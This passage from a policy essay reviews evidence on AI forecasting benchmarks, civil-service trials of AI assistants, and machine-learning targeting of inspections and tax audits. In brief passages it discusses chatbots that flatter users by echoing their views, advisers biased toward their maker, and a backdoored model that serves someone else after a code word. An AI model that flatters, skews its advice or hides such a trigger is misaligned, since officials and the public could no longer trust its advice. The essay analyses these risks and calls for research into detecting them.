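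The human baseline is also old. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and share no questions with the latest models, so the result depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasises this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The 2024 baseline came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little geopolitical judgement. Some AI systems may also simply copy prediction-market prices. When GPT-4.5 could see these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

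Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but no better. The system's explanations for its forecasts referred heavily to market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters held their probability of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90. This is a single decision, chosen by a firm with a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, a government that already has market prices gains little from an AI system that repeats them.

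Developers can also enter many systems, and with enough evaluations one will eventually beat the human mark by chance, as one superforecaster says in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. This may have happened already. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

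Metaculus's tournaments, now called FutureEval, avoid the worst of these problems. People and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecasts with those of the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

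| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026, is very close to zero (p = 0.935). I would put more weight on it than on the ForecastBench result, because the human forecasts were fresh. The professionals still have some advantages. Four of the ten individually beat every bot in the summer, and in the spring the professional team was closer on 64 per cent of the questions, though the bots often won by larger margins.

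The bots varied greatly in quality. All 274 of the summer's bots combined scored −12.08, far below the team of the ten best. A ministry that bought an average forecasting system would not get expert-level forecasts, and it would need a record of tests to know which systems to buy.

In the summer of 2026 an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported. Metaculus forecasters had earlier given this a 15 per cent chance. The cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, treats such results as exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). But he no longer believes, as he did a year earlier, that language models can't compete with the best people on social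 and political questions.

Even if AI never forecasts better than the best humans, its low price could change who uses forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7 per cent chance. A second system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody will know for years how accurate these forecasts were. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Few officials would do that for a routine decision, but many might pay $8 for an AI forecast.

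### Predicting what a policy would do

The tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen, while most of the advice in Shulman's story is about what would happen if the government did something, such as approving challenge trials or buying more vaccine. De Neufville makes a related complaint about traditional forecasting, that decision makers can't work out what to do from a single probability because they also need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely.

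There is much less evidence on conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year earlier and found it significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems didn't seem to fully understand the idea of a conditional. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. They expected gradual improvement and were preparing a better test.

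An accurate conditional forecast can still be bad advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all outbreaks are severe, and that towns close their schools in 80 per cent of severe outbreaks and 20 per cent of mild ones. Closing schools cuts the chance that hospitals fill up from 60 to 40 per cent in a severe outbreak, and from 10 to 5 per cent in a mild one. A perfectly accurate forecaster will give a 33 per cent chance of full hospitals in towns that close their schools and 20 per cent in towns that don't, because the towns that close them mostly have severe outbreaks. A minister who took those figures as advice would keep the schools open, even though the average risk would be 35 per cent if no town closed its schools and 22.5 per cent if every town did.

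The remedy is to ask separately about severe and mild outbreaks, and about anything else that affects both the decision and the result. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also works only if someone has thought of the right factors.

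Policy advice is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. To get around this, the Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. The game is much simpler than a real country, but researchers could use it to measure how much accuracy a system loses as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal, and that loss might be similar outside the game.

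Social-science experiments could provide a check closer to real policy, because random assignment separates the effect of a treatment from the reasons people chose it. But the results may have been in a model's training data, so a correct answer could be recalled rather than predicted. The same problem affects any test on past events. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) found in *ChatMacro*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper, that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts looked as good as those from standard methods when they asked it to pretend it was at an earlier date. The forecasts they collected in real time were mostly inaccurate and out of date. Systems that search the news should do better than a plain chatbot, but an agency should be wary of any supplier whose record consists of tests on past events.

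### Epidemics, rare events and distant dates

The result least favourable to Shulman's example comes from *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), which tested language models on quantities that grow faster than linearly and may suddenly change course, as often happens in epidemics and finance. The models had to assign probabilities across a range of possible values, and the more capable models did worse. This pattern appeared in a simulated world whose outcomes the models couldn't have seen in training. Other methods and models may not share the fault, so the result doesn't show that AI is useless in a pandemic. But a government that chose its pandemic adviser by general ability could choose badly.

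A system could also rank first on ordinary forecasting scores while being poor at estimating the chances of rare disasters, which preparedness depends on. Suppose the true chance of a pandemic next year is 3 per cent and a forecaster puts it at 1 per cent. On average, the mistake adds (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 to the Brier score for that question, one-fiftieth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. Yet if a pandemic costs $10 trillion, the same mistake lowers the estimated maximum value of complete prevention from $300 billion a year to $100 billion.

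Human crowds have a similar weakness. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI systems that rely on crowd prices could reproduce that bias.

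In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gives a more basic reason why long-term questions are difficult, which is that they provide few independent cases to learn from. A developer can train AI on what happens to a million workers next year, and those cases are largely independent. But there is only one world economy, and a model trained on the 2008 recession has also learned a good deal about unemployment and health in the years that followed, so those can no longer serve as fresh tests. Shulman expects advanced AI to do much better than today's macroeconomic forecasters, but to fall well short of what it could do if it had billions of planets to learn from.

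Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it solved one. Governments preparing for advanced AI would want good forecasts of AI progress, and underestimates would tempt them to wait.

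Commercial pressure may not correct these weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* points out that firms will build forecasting tools for financial trading anyway but have much less reason to build tools for predicting other things. In July, Alexander guessed that the best bots were very slightly ahead of the best humans in finance and very slightly behind in everything else.

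### Would better forecasts change what governments do?

One of Rob Wiblin's objections in the interview with Shulman is that intelligence alone can't answer some social questions, because someone would have to run the experiment first. Shulman replies that some people already predict such things better than others, so prediction must involve some skill. For example, people who understood vaccine development well were more likely to see that it could go much faster than before. He argues that applying far more thought to such questions should bring further progress.

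Tournament results so far support part of each side of this objection. They confirm that forecasting skill exists and that AI can have it, but they don't yet show that AI can go far beyond the best people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue against worrying about near-term superintelligence, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. Alexander disagrees with them in general but hasn't found a decisive refutation of this prediction, and he expects it to be settled in the next year or two. If they are right, governments could still get expert forecasts cheaply and quickly, but some of Shulman's larger hopes would be unachievable.

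Another objection is that people won't trust the advice, however good its record. Shulman answers that not everyone has to trust it. A president or party leader could act on advice from AI that their own allies had built or audited. If even 5 per cent of voters switched sides because of credible assessments, politicians would have a strong reason to care about them. He also thinks rival parties could each train AI for accuracy, examine its internal workings to find what it treats as true, and arrive at the same answers, which would itself be persuasive.

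A little experimental evidence suggests that people can benefit from AI advice when they want it. In *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. Some had an assistant designed to give high-quality advice, and others had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events happen. Both groups did significantly better than a control group with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Because the deliberately flawed assistant also helped, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from good forecasting advice. The participants also had no party or career to protect, so officials may respond to AI advice differently.

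Alexander tried two commercial systems, which gave a 1 and a 2.2 per cent chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. People in his movement were putting a lot of money and effort into securing such a treaty. He decided the question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his view of the world. He may have been right, since so few treaties of this kind exist to learn from, but a minister could use the same excuse to dismiss any unwelcome forecast.

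Advice protects an official from blame only if superiors or voters also trust its source, so cover from blame depends on trust even more than knowledge does. Alexander thinks AI may have an advantage because a well-known branded system is easier to cite than a little-known group of superforecasters. The danger is that officials follow bad advice for the same reason. Tournaments don't measure these effects. Measuring them would require observing whether officials with AI advice report bad news sooner or are more willing to take sensible risks.

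Wiblin's third objection is that politics is a contest over power. As president, Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and his opponents were less enthusiastic. They could have asked their own AI advisers how to slow it down. Shulman replies that many voters and activists would find such sabotage horrible, and that it benefits the saboteurs mainly when the public blames the wrong people. Voters with good AI advice could distinguish the harm done by a hurricane from the harm done by a poor response to it, and could punish whoever was responsible.

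This works only if voters want to know. Shulman's example also relies heavily on political self-interest, because in several of his steps AI explains to leaders how a good policy would help them stay in power. If a bad policy would help them more, the same AI would be useful for pursuing that policy too. Forecasting tests don't answer this objection, since an accurate forecast is equally available to someone who wants the bad outcome.

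The adviser itself may also be biased. Shulman gives the example of officials who ask ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, its maker, and get a recommendation that suits the company. Users can also be the source of bias. Many people prefer news that flatters their side, and Shulman worries that they would accept AI that did the same with a respectable excuse, even though few would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them. Alexander complains that chatbots at their worst work out a user's opinions from past conversations and repeat them.

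An agency could catch general flattery by checking an adviser's record, because an adviser that always told its users what they hoped to hear would do badly on questions with known answers. Selective bias would be much harder to catch. If a well-calibrated system shifted its forecasts by 30 percentage points on five questions about regulating its maker and left 995 others alone, its expected Brier score over the thousand would rise by only 0.00045. Forecasting questions also don't cover advice about what a government should value or which options it should consider.

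Some of the value of forecasting may come from doing it. Harford compares an AI forecast to an AI essay, because a person who has AI write an essay misses the thinking involved in drafting it. Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes forecasts and scenarios on demand. In a comment on it, a reader with experience of scenario planning argues that the main benefit for government often comes from having the relevant people think about the future together, and that leaving this to AI might narrow the options to those the computer produced. Officials could keep the discussion and use AI within it, but that would take more of their time than a five-minute query.

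To counter bias towards a model's maker, Shulman proposes having people from different factions help build and audit the models. He thinks this would be fairly easy once the technology is mature, because every party could train its own model. Early on, one company or country may be well ahead and unwilling to let others inspect its model. A developer could also train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular code word and then serve someone else. Shulman thinks it would currently be very hard to rule out such a trigger in a model from another company or country, and he urges governments to fund research on how to find them.

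## Trials with civil servants

Forecasting tests measure how well an AI system performs by itself. In a ministry, an official would normally question the tool and decide how to use its answer, so a trial has to measure the two together. Governments have run many such trials since 2024, mostly with general-purpose chatbots that draft, summarise and answer questions about documents. Only a few trials assigned the tool at random.

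### Randomised experiments

The experiment closest to policy work has no published results yet. In *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, Leigh and Wong (2024) registered a plan to give 10 to 20 Australian public servants four fictional tasks similar to their usual work, with 30 minutes for each. Everyone would do two tasks with generative AI and two without, and senior public servants outside the study would grade the answers for quality. Comparing each person's work with and without AI controls for differences in skill between people, but a trial with 40 to 80 answers could detect only a large effect. The trial was due to end in October 2024, and the registry lists no paper or data from it.

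The Central Bank of Ireland did publish its results, in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The trial involved 143 of the bank's staff, about 7 per cent of the total. Each person answered questions about either an insurer's solvency report, which can run to 100 pages, or a large insurance dataset. After a practice round without AI, the researchers randomly gave some people an application built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the others worked from a PDF or a spreadsheet. Carey (2024) registered the trial under the same title and scheduled it for early May 2024, but problems with access to the software delayed the start.

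On the documents task, people with AI took an average of 33 minutes, 34 per cent less than the 50 minutes taken by people without it. Their answers also scored 17 per cent higher, at 2.21 against 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 4. On the data task, AI lowered scores by 12 per cent (32.3 against 36.5 out of 40) and made no significant difference to the time taken.

The true gain in quality on documents is probably smaller than 17 per cent. Two of the questions could reasonably be answered with a plain yes or no, but markers gave such answers only 0 or 1. Among participants without AI, 35 per cent answered one of these questions that way and 25 per cent the other, while the application's wordier answers avoided the penalty. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and practice scores also reduces the gain to about 12 per cent. Participants reported their own times, and around a quarter of them dropped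 out.

AI helped when the answer was in one section of the report, but people with AI did worse when they had to combine information from across it. Policy analysts often have to do this. People who had scored in the lower half in the practice round gained the most.

The data task attracted many data professionals, who scored 91 per cent without AI, so AI had little room to improve their work. The researchers randomised access to AI among the people who chose this task, so that choice doesn't explain the loss with AI. But less skilled staff might have benefited more, and within the AI group, people with more experience of generative AI scored higher.

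A trial at a second central bank had better results. In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) randomly gave employees of the National Bank of Slovakia access to generative AI and found large improvements in quality and speed for most of them. The tool was more useful for non-routine work. In a simulation, reassigning tasks among workers who had AI raised the bank's output by 7.3 per cent, a gain that a pilot would miss if it only handed out licences.

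Central banks employ highly educated people who read and write for a living, so neither result is strong evidence about a benefits office. But large randomised trials are possible, and *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports one that ran between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. The researchers randomly gave half of the workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, and measured how work patterns changed instead of relying on workers' own reports. The big government pilots of Copilot had no such control group.

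### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known pilot is the UK's, which gave Copilot, then running on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, to 20,000 government employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Users chose a band in a survey, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts counted each answer at the middle of its band, with 60 minutes as the maximum. Seventeen per cent of users noticed no clear saving, and 82 per cent said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

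A UK government press release converted this to nearly two weeks a year for each person, or a full year of work for 1,130 people. The second figure is right only if all 20,000 saved 13 days each, a total of 260,000 days, or 1,130 working years of 230 days. A note to Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* describes the figures as averages across the full 20,000, but only 7,115 people answered the survey. If everyone else saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes a day. That is surely too pessimistic, but the survey alone can't rule it out.

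Other pilots produced higher and lower estimates. The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to 3,549 staff from October 2024 to March 2025, and Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) reported that they saved 19 minutes a day. These staff worked in central offices, not with the public. The pilot was better designed than most because the department's *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* compared 1,716 users with 2,535 people who didn't have the tool. Users rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. But according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the department acknowledged that it hadn't allocated licences at random or surveyed anyone beforehand. The users may therefore have been more productive, or more pleased with their work, from the start.

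In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency distributed more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024 to staff nominated by their agencies. Users reported saving an hour a day on tasks such as taking minutes, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day*. In a British trial of coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub and Google, government programmers reported saving 28 days a year each, or about 54 minutes per working day, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*.

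### Two more cautious evaluations

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 of the licences in the 20,000-person pilot and did its own evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation, so it collected little data on it. But colleagues without Copilot said in interviews that they hadn't noticed any improvement in the people who had it.

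The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. The analysts then made two corrections that the national survey lacked. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot. These corrections reduced the estimated saving per task from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 1.7 hours to 0.4 for editing. The saving for drafting documents fell least, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Scheduling went from no saving to a loss of 0.6 hours, based on only 14 diary entries. In the national survey, the estimated saving for scheduling was 9 minutes.

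Even after these corrections, the diaries roughly agree with the national figure. Multiplying each corrected saving by the number of times people reported that task gives about 610 hours for 300 diaries, or 24 minutes per person per working day. The two evaluations therefore have similar estimates of how much time users think they saved, but reach different conclusions about whether that is evidence of higher productivity.

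The licence holders who returned usable diaries, only about a third of the total, were probably heavier Copilot users than most. Microsoft's records show an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per user per working day, while the diaries contain nearly one task per person per day, and many tasks take several prompts. Volunteers for the pilot supplied 82 per cent of the usable diaries, but they were no more satisfied than people picked at random, so enthusiasm may not have skewed the results much.

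The department also watched six Copilot users and five non-users do short tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with / without Copilot | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
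| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

With 11 people, any of these differences could reflect who happened to take part. But the pattern is close to the Irish one, with a large gain on reading documents and a loss on analysing data. The data result also shows a weakness of the diaries, where people said Copilot saved them time on data analysis. It is easier for users to notice that a table appeared quickly than that it is wrong. The slides would also look like a success in a survey of minutes saved, because Copilot users made them almost eight minutes faster, but they were much less accurate.

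The Australian Treasury tested Copilot with 218 staff for 14 weeks from May to August 2024. *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury* reports that almost two-thirds of users found it suitable for basic administrative work. Its value for more complex work was limited, partly by the product itself and partly by privacy and security restrictions. Only 22 per cent used it at least four or five times a week. British policy staff similarly complained that Copilot handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly. An average over all tasks and professions therefore depends heavily on who is in the sample, and a ministry staffed mainly by lawyers should expect less benefit than one staffed mainly by people who write up meetings.

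The Treasury also calculated that Copilot would pay for itself if it saved a mid-level official about 13 minutes a week, according to ACS's *Treasury releases Microsoft Copilot trial results*. The British figure of 26 minutes a day is ten times that, so the licence could be worth buying even if users overstated their savings several times over. But 13 minutes is about 0.6 per cent of a working week, so a tool can be good value without making a government noticeably more capable.

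### From minutes to output

A British civil servant on a 37-hour week works 444 minutes a day, so saving 26 minutes is just under 6 per cent. If users spent all of that time on more of the same work, each would produce about 6 per cent more. On these numbers, that is close to an upper limit for this kind of tool, because some of the time will go elsewhere and some staff will save no time.

The European Central Bank has done a similar calculation for workers in general. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that AI users in 11 euro area countries said they saved a median of three hours a week in 2026. The bank puts this at 7.7 per cent of working time, in an extract in Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*. But only 48.8 per cent of workers both used AI and saved time, so the saving across the whole workforce is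 about 3.8 per cent. This raises output only if people spend the saved hours producing something and their employer can use the extra capacity. If half the hours go on other things, the gain is 1.9 per cent.

Some people at the Department for Business and Trade said they used the time they saved for more strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. Time spent on walks may well benefit staff, but it doesn't reduce a backlog of work.

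Time saved on one step can also be lost at the next. In a hypothetical licensing office, caseworkers draft 40 decisions a week and lawyers can review at most 40. If AI cuts drafting time by 34 per cent, as it did on the Irish documents task, the caseworkers can draft 60, but the office still issues only 40. Either 20 more drafts pile up each week or the caseworkers stop early. In a survey, the caseworkers would truthfully report a large time saving. If the AI drafts contain more mistakes and take 10 per cent longer to review, the office issues only 36 decisions a week.

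If the lawyers had instead been waiting for work, with capacity to review 60 drafts, they would have cleared every draft, and the office would have issued 50 per cent more licences from the same saving in drafting time. An agency therefore needs to know which stage of its work has the backlog before it can predict how much an assistant will help. None of the pilots reported this, so their average time savings can't be converted into cases decided or inspections completed.

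Employment records also suggest that much of the time saved does not lead to measurable gains. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* describes a study of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that chatbots ought to affect, in which the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found modest productivity gains and almost no change in pay or working hours. However, pay is a poor measure of what a ministry produces, and the study covered early chatbots.

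### How far old results apply to new models

Nearly all this evidence comes from tools that officials used in 2024 or early 2025. Governments are slow to publish. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of another assistant, came out on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. More recent evidence tends to come from surveys, such as *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), which asked public employees in several countries how they thought the tools affected their productivity.

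The losses on particular tasks are probably the most out of date. GPT-4o had trouble combining scattered information and analysing data, and the models of late 2026 are much better at both. They can read far longer documents and write and run code to check their calculations. An official using one of them would probably do better on the Irish data task than the trial participants did. The gains on simple document work are more likely to be a minimum. Forecasting AI went from clearly behind the best humans to roughly level with them within a year, so an assistant may now be able to do things that Copilot couldn't do in 2024.

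Other findings depend less on how capable the model is. People will still misjudge how long a task would have taken, and the same security restrictions will still keep a stronger model from reading the same files. Faster drafting also makes an unchanged review step matter more, because the lawyers in the invented office would still review 40 decisions a week even if drafting became instant.

AI that could also review decisions would remove the limit set by human review. Pilots of 2024 assistants can't show what would happen then, because those tools helped individuals with their own tasks and didn't change the procedure. The law may still require a person to review the decision, and reviewers may check less carefully as mistakes become rarer. Even in 2024, 43 per cent of diary-study participants at the Department for Business and Trade said they hadn't come across any false information from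 Copilot, and the evaluation couldn't show how many of them had missed it.

### Whether decisions improved

No trial has measured whether officials make better decisions with a general AI assistant. In the Irish trial, markers graded how well people understood a report, and the pilots mostly measured time and satisfaction. Leigh and Wong planned to grade policy advice, which is closer to decision-making, but only through written answers to fictional tasks.

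*Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is the registered plan for a trial in Sri Lanka that will randomise about 60 officials who draft or review policy documents. Half will have access to an AI tool for a year from September 2026. The tool searches government papers and evaluations of past projects, and links its answers to the originals. The main outcomes are the officials' attitudes and their own accounts of how they use evidence, but the researchers will also check the policy documents for signs of evidence use. With about 30 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.73 standard deviations or more, which is large. Even if officials cite more research, they may be using it to defend choices they had already made.

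Some decisions get a later check that a trial could use. Tribunals overturn decisions on benefits, and auditors find payments that an agency should never have made. A department could give AI to randomly chosen teams, then compare them with the other teams on how many decisions they made and how many were later overturned or faulted. The trial would take a year or two and wouldn't need any new technology. It wouldn't work for one-off choices such as when to close schools in a pandemic.

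## AI in routine administration: monitoring, enforcement and speed

Tools built for a single public function are often easier to judge than general assistants because the work produces a recorded result, such as whether an inspection found a violation or a tax audit found unpaid tax. For years, agencies have used models to choose inspections and audits, and a few have let researchers test the choices in the field. Most of these models are ordinary statistical software, much simpler than a chatbot. Some have made an agency far better at finding violations, while others have done worse than the officials they were meant to help.

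### Choosing where to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee. Italy's revenue agency audits about 2 per cent of sole traders' tax returns. Because these agencies check so few cases, their choice of which ones to check matters a great deal.

A risk model ranks the sites an agency could inspect. Its builders collect records of past inspections, including what the agency knew about each site beforehand and what the inspector found. One common method, the random forest, builds hundreds of decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree sorts sites by a series of simple questions, such as whether a site has more than ten employees or had a violation in the last five years. The model gives every site a predicted chance of violation, and inspectors start at the top of the list.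 Suppose 500 of 10,000 sites have a serious violation and the agency can make 200 visits. Choosing sites at random would find about 10 violators. If 30 per cent of the 200 top-ranked sites are in violation, visiting those sites would find 60.

A model trained on inspection records learns only from sites that inspectors chose to visit. If they always went to chemical plants and never to dry cleaners, the records contain nothing about dry cleaners, even if many of them leak solvent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It can get worse over time, because inspectors who follow the model's list add more records from the same kinds of site. A good score on past data shows that the model can predict what inspectors found at the sites they visited, but it may be weak evidence of how well the model predicts violations elsewhere.

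Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, found a partial solution to this problem for Italian tax audits. The agency has five years to audit a return, so auditors sometimes pass over a return one year and audit it later, which shows what an earlier audit would have found. Replacing the least promising 10 per cent of audits with the most promising of these later audits would have raised detected evasion by 39 per cent. Dropping the least promising 10 per cent without replacing them would have lowered detected evasion by only 3.1 per cent, so each replacement would have had to find about four times as much as an average audit.

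That is a lot to expect from returns nobody has examined. Somebody chose to make even the later audits, though the researchers found them broadly similar to other audits. Their more cautious calculation assumes that the replacements are only average and gives a gain of 6.5 per cent.

### Hazardous waste and workplace injuries

A more direct check is to inspect the sites a model selects. The E&E Lab, a research group that has worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 2015, built a model to predict severe violations of hazardous-waste rules. The model's data covered only about 2 per cent of sites. Tests on past records suggested the model would raise the hit rate (the share of inspections that find a severe violation) by 46 per cent. The EPA's regulators weren't convinced, so the lab proposed a national trial to compare the model's choices with theirs.

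In preliminary results from the University of Chicago (2019), inspectors found severe violations at 22 per cent of the sites the EPA chose and 40 per cent of the sites the model chose. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* puts the final improvement at 79 per cent, and the lab puts it at 82 per cent. The estimate from old records was therefore too low in this case, though selective labels could as easily have made it too high. The EPA later used the model nationwide.

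This is a much bigger gain than any of the office-assistant pilots suggest. On the preliminary figures, an agency that wanted to catch 400 serious violators would need 1,000 inspections with the model and about 1,800 without it. But the model can't carry out the inspections. According to E&E News' *Watchdog*, the EPA's inspector general found that the EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large hazardous-waste producers between 2020 and 2024, leaving about a fifth unvisited.

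Inspectors may also ignore a model's advice. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* proposes a randomised trial to test this with a newer model for enforcing the Clean Air Act, which the researchers think could almost double the detection rate. They would give inspectors access to the model's predictions in stages, then check whether inspections and pollution changed. Other regulators are following the EPA. According to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026), England's environmental regulator plans to replace routine, scheduled inspections with ones based on risk. It also wants to scan companies' waste returns for anomalies and use economic data to spot environmental risks from insolvency.

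Catching violators is only worthwhile if it prevents harm, and inspections don't always change the worst offenders. For example, an inspection might prevent one of 40 expected injuries at a quarry but five of 20 at a warehouse. An agency that uses a model to predict injuries would inspect the quarry. To choose the warehouse, it would need a model that predicts how many injuries an inspection would prevent.

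*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) could estimate how many injuries inspections prevent because OSHA had allocated some of them at random. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. Sending inspectors where they would prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many, and sending them where a machine-learning model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers put the benefit at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. They calculated all these figures from past data, and OSHA's inspectors never worked from a list of workplaces chosen in either way.

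### Tax officials against algorithms

Tax inspectors in Senegal chose audit targets better than an algorithm did. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had inspectors select half of the country's annual audits and a transparent scoring formula select the other half. The formula's audits detected 47 per cent less evasion and were less cost-effective, and inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. The researchers attribute this to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that a machine-learning model would have increased detected evasion only moderately, so the formula's simplicity wasn't the main problem.

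Another Senegalese study had the opposite result. Officials there usually value a property for tax by visiting it. *AI for social good*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, describes an algorithm that predicts the value from features the officials record. The algorithm increased the tax base and revenue and corrected the officials' undervaluation of expensive properties, although it tended to overvalue the cheapest ones. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) attributes the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge rather than collusion. Taxpayers who owed the same amount didn't mind whether an algorithm had set it.

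The difference between the studies plausibly comes from what officials can know. Much of a house's value depends on visible features that anyone can record. By contrast, a firm that evades tax hides the evidence, and an experienced inspector may know which accountants or trades to suspect even though no database includes this information.

Bullock and colleagues cite a case from an Indian state where evaders use fake firms to claim tax credits for purchases that never happened. Inspectors confirmed that 53 per cent of the firms flagged by an algorithm were fake, compared with 38 per cent under the existing method. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) withheld a random group of flagged firms from inspection to measure what the inspections achieved. They found no significant increase in cancelled registrations or recovered tax, which they attribute to selection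 bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures.

Collecting the money is slow in Italy too. An audit typically takes two to five months, but 7 per cent of audited taxpayers appeal and another 37 per cent neither pay nor appeal in time. These disputes can go through several courts over many years. That helps explain why the 39 per cent increase in detected evasion would increase the money taxpayers promptly paid by only 29 per cent.

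### Stopping bad payments

Stopping a fraudulent payment is better than trying to recover it afterwards, so payment checks have to be fast. The US Treasury uses machine learning to detect cheque fraud almost in real time. In *Statement of Renata Miskell*, Miskell (2026) told Congress that this had prevented or recovered more than $1.9 billion in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Miskell doesn't estimate how much of that the Treasury's older methods would have caught.

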